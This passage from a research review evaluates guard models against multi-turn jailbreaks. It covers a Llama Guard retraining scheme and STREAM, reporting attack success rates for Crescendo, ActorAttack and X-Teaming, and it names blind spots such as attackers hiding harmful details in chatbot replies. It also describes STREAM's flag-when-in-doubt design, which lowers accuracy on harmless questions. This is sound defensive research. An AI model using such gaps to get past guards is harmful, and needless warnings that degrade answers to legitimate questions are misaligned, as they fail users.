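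The same model with the same kind of training caught only 24.1% of the attacks in SafeDialBench. It probably did better on the small test because that test resembles the training data more closely. Kim's unsafe training examples came from the coded attacks of Gibbs and colleagues and from Anthropic's red-teaming records, and the safe ones came from a separate Anthropic collection of helpful and harmless chats. A guard could separate those two groups by style. Kim doesn't name the source of the 93 harmless conversations in the small test. If they came from the same Anthropic collection, the guard may have classified them as safe because they resembled its safe training examples. SafeDialBench doesn't have these stylistic cues, and the low recall there suggests that the training did not give Llama Guard a general ability to detect multi-turn attacks from the user's messages.

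Removing the replies also creates problems that better training can't solve. The guard can't interpret messages that refer back to a reply, or tell whether the chatbot refused or has already started to help, a limitation that Kim acknowledges. Since the input never contains a reply, this approach can't replace reply screening. Kim did not test attackers who know about the compression and could hide the harmful details by getting the chatbot to write them.

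### STREAM, a moderator trained on dialogues

In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present STREAM, a small guard model trained specifically for conversations. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5B reasoning model, on 2,177 multi-turn dialogues produced by attacks such as ActorAttack and Chain of Attack on GPT-4 models.

Human annotators decided whether each turn showed an intention to attack, assigned it to one or more of 37 harm categories, and rated its severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for each label, and the small model was trained on these explanations and the resulting warnings. Guards trained on single messages lack this kind of data.

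However, the annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start. Someone who knows that a conversation will end with a request for bomb-making instructions may see hostile intent in an opening question about the history of mining. A deployed guard doesn't have that information, and an ordinary user could ask the same question. Training on such labels may help the guard detect attacks early, but may also teach it to flag innocent questions.

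When STREAM detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message. It doesn't block anything, so the target model determines the response. Kuo and colleagues gave the existing guards the multi-turn dialogues and used the guards' verdicts to add warnings in the same way. The table shows average attack success rates across Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming.

| Guard | GPT-4.1 as target | o4-mini as target | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano 8B as target |
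|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.3% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 66.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| STREAM's base model, before training | 79.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| STREAM | 40.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

The most informative comparison is between STREAM and its base model, because they have the same size and architecture. Before training, the 1.5B model did about as well as Llama Guard 3. After training, it cut attack success by a further 17 to 39 points. This supports the hypothesis that guards miss multi-turn attacks partly because their training data lacks them. A general ability to follow a conversation was not enough for good detection, at least at this small size.

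Llama Guard's small effect is harder to interpret because its warning only named a harm category, while STREAM's warning describes the danger in a sentence. GPT-4.1 may have ignored some of Llama Guard's correct warnings for lack of detail. The experiment therefore does not measure either guard's recall, and a system that blocked every flagged message would probably show different gaps between them.

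The averages combine very different results for different attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the target, STREAM lowered the success rate of Crescendo from 88% to 18% and that of ActorAttack from 62% to 14%. X-Teaming still succeeded 90% of the time, and its rates on the other two targets were 86% and 92%. All the published rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 attempts per attack, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. An attack counted as successful only if the judge, another copy of GPT-4.1, gave the output the most harmful score on a ten-point scale.

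Kuo and colleagues report no false positive rate on harmless conversations. They tested instead whether the target models could still answer school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions. The missing rate matters more because STREAM's instructions favour warnings. They tell the model to flag any potential risk and, "when in doubt, choose 1", which means issuing a warning.

Those results suggest that STREAM may raise false alarms. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM, but only to 91.1% with Llama Guard. The test has 1,140 questions on 57 subjects, so GPT-4.1 answered about 47 fewer correctly with STREAM. Warnings on harmless questions about subjects such as medicine or computer security could have led it to refuse or hedge. The drop can't be converted into a false positive rate, because GPT-4.1 may have answered many other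 questions correctly despite a needless warning.
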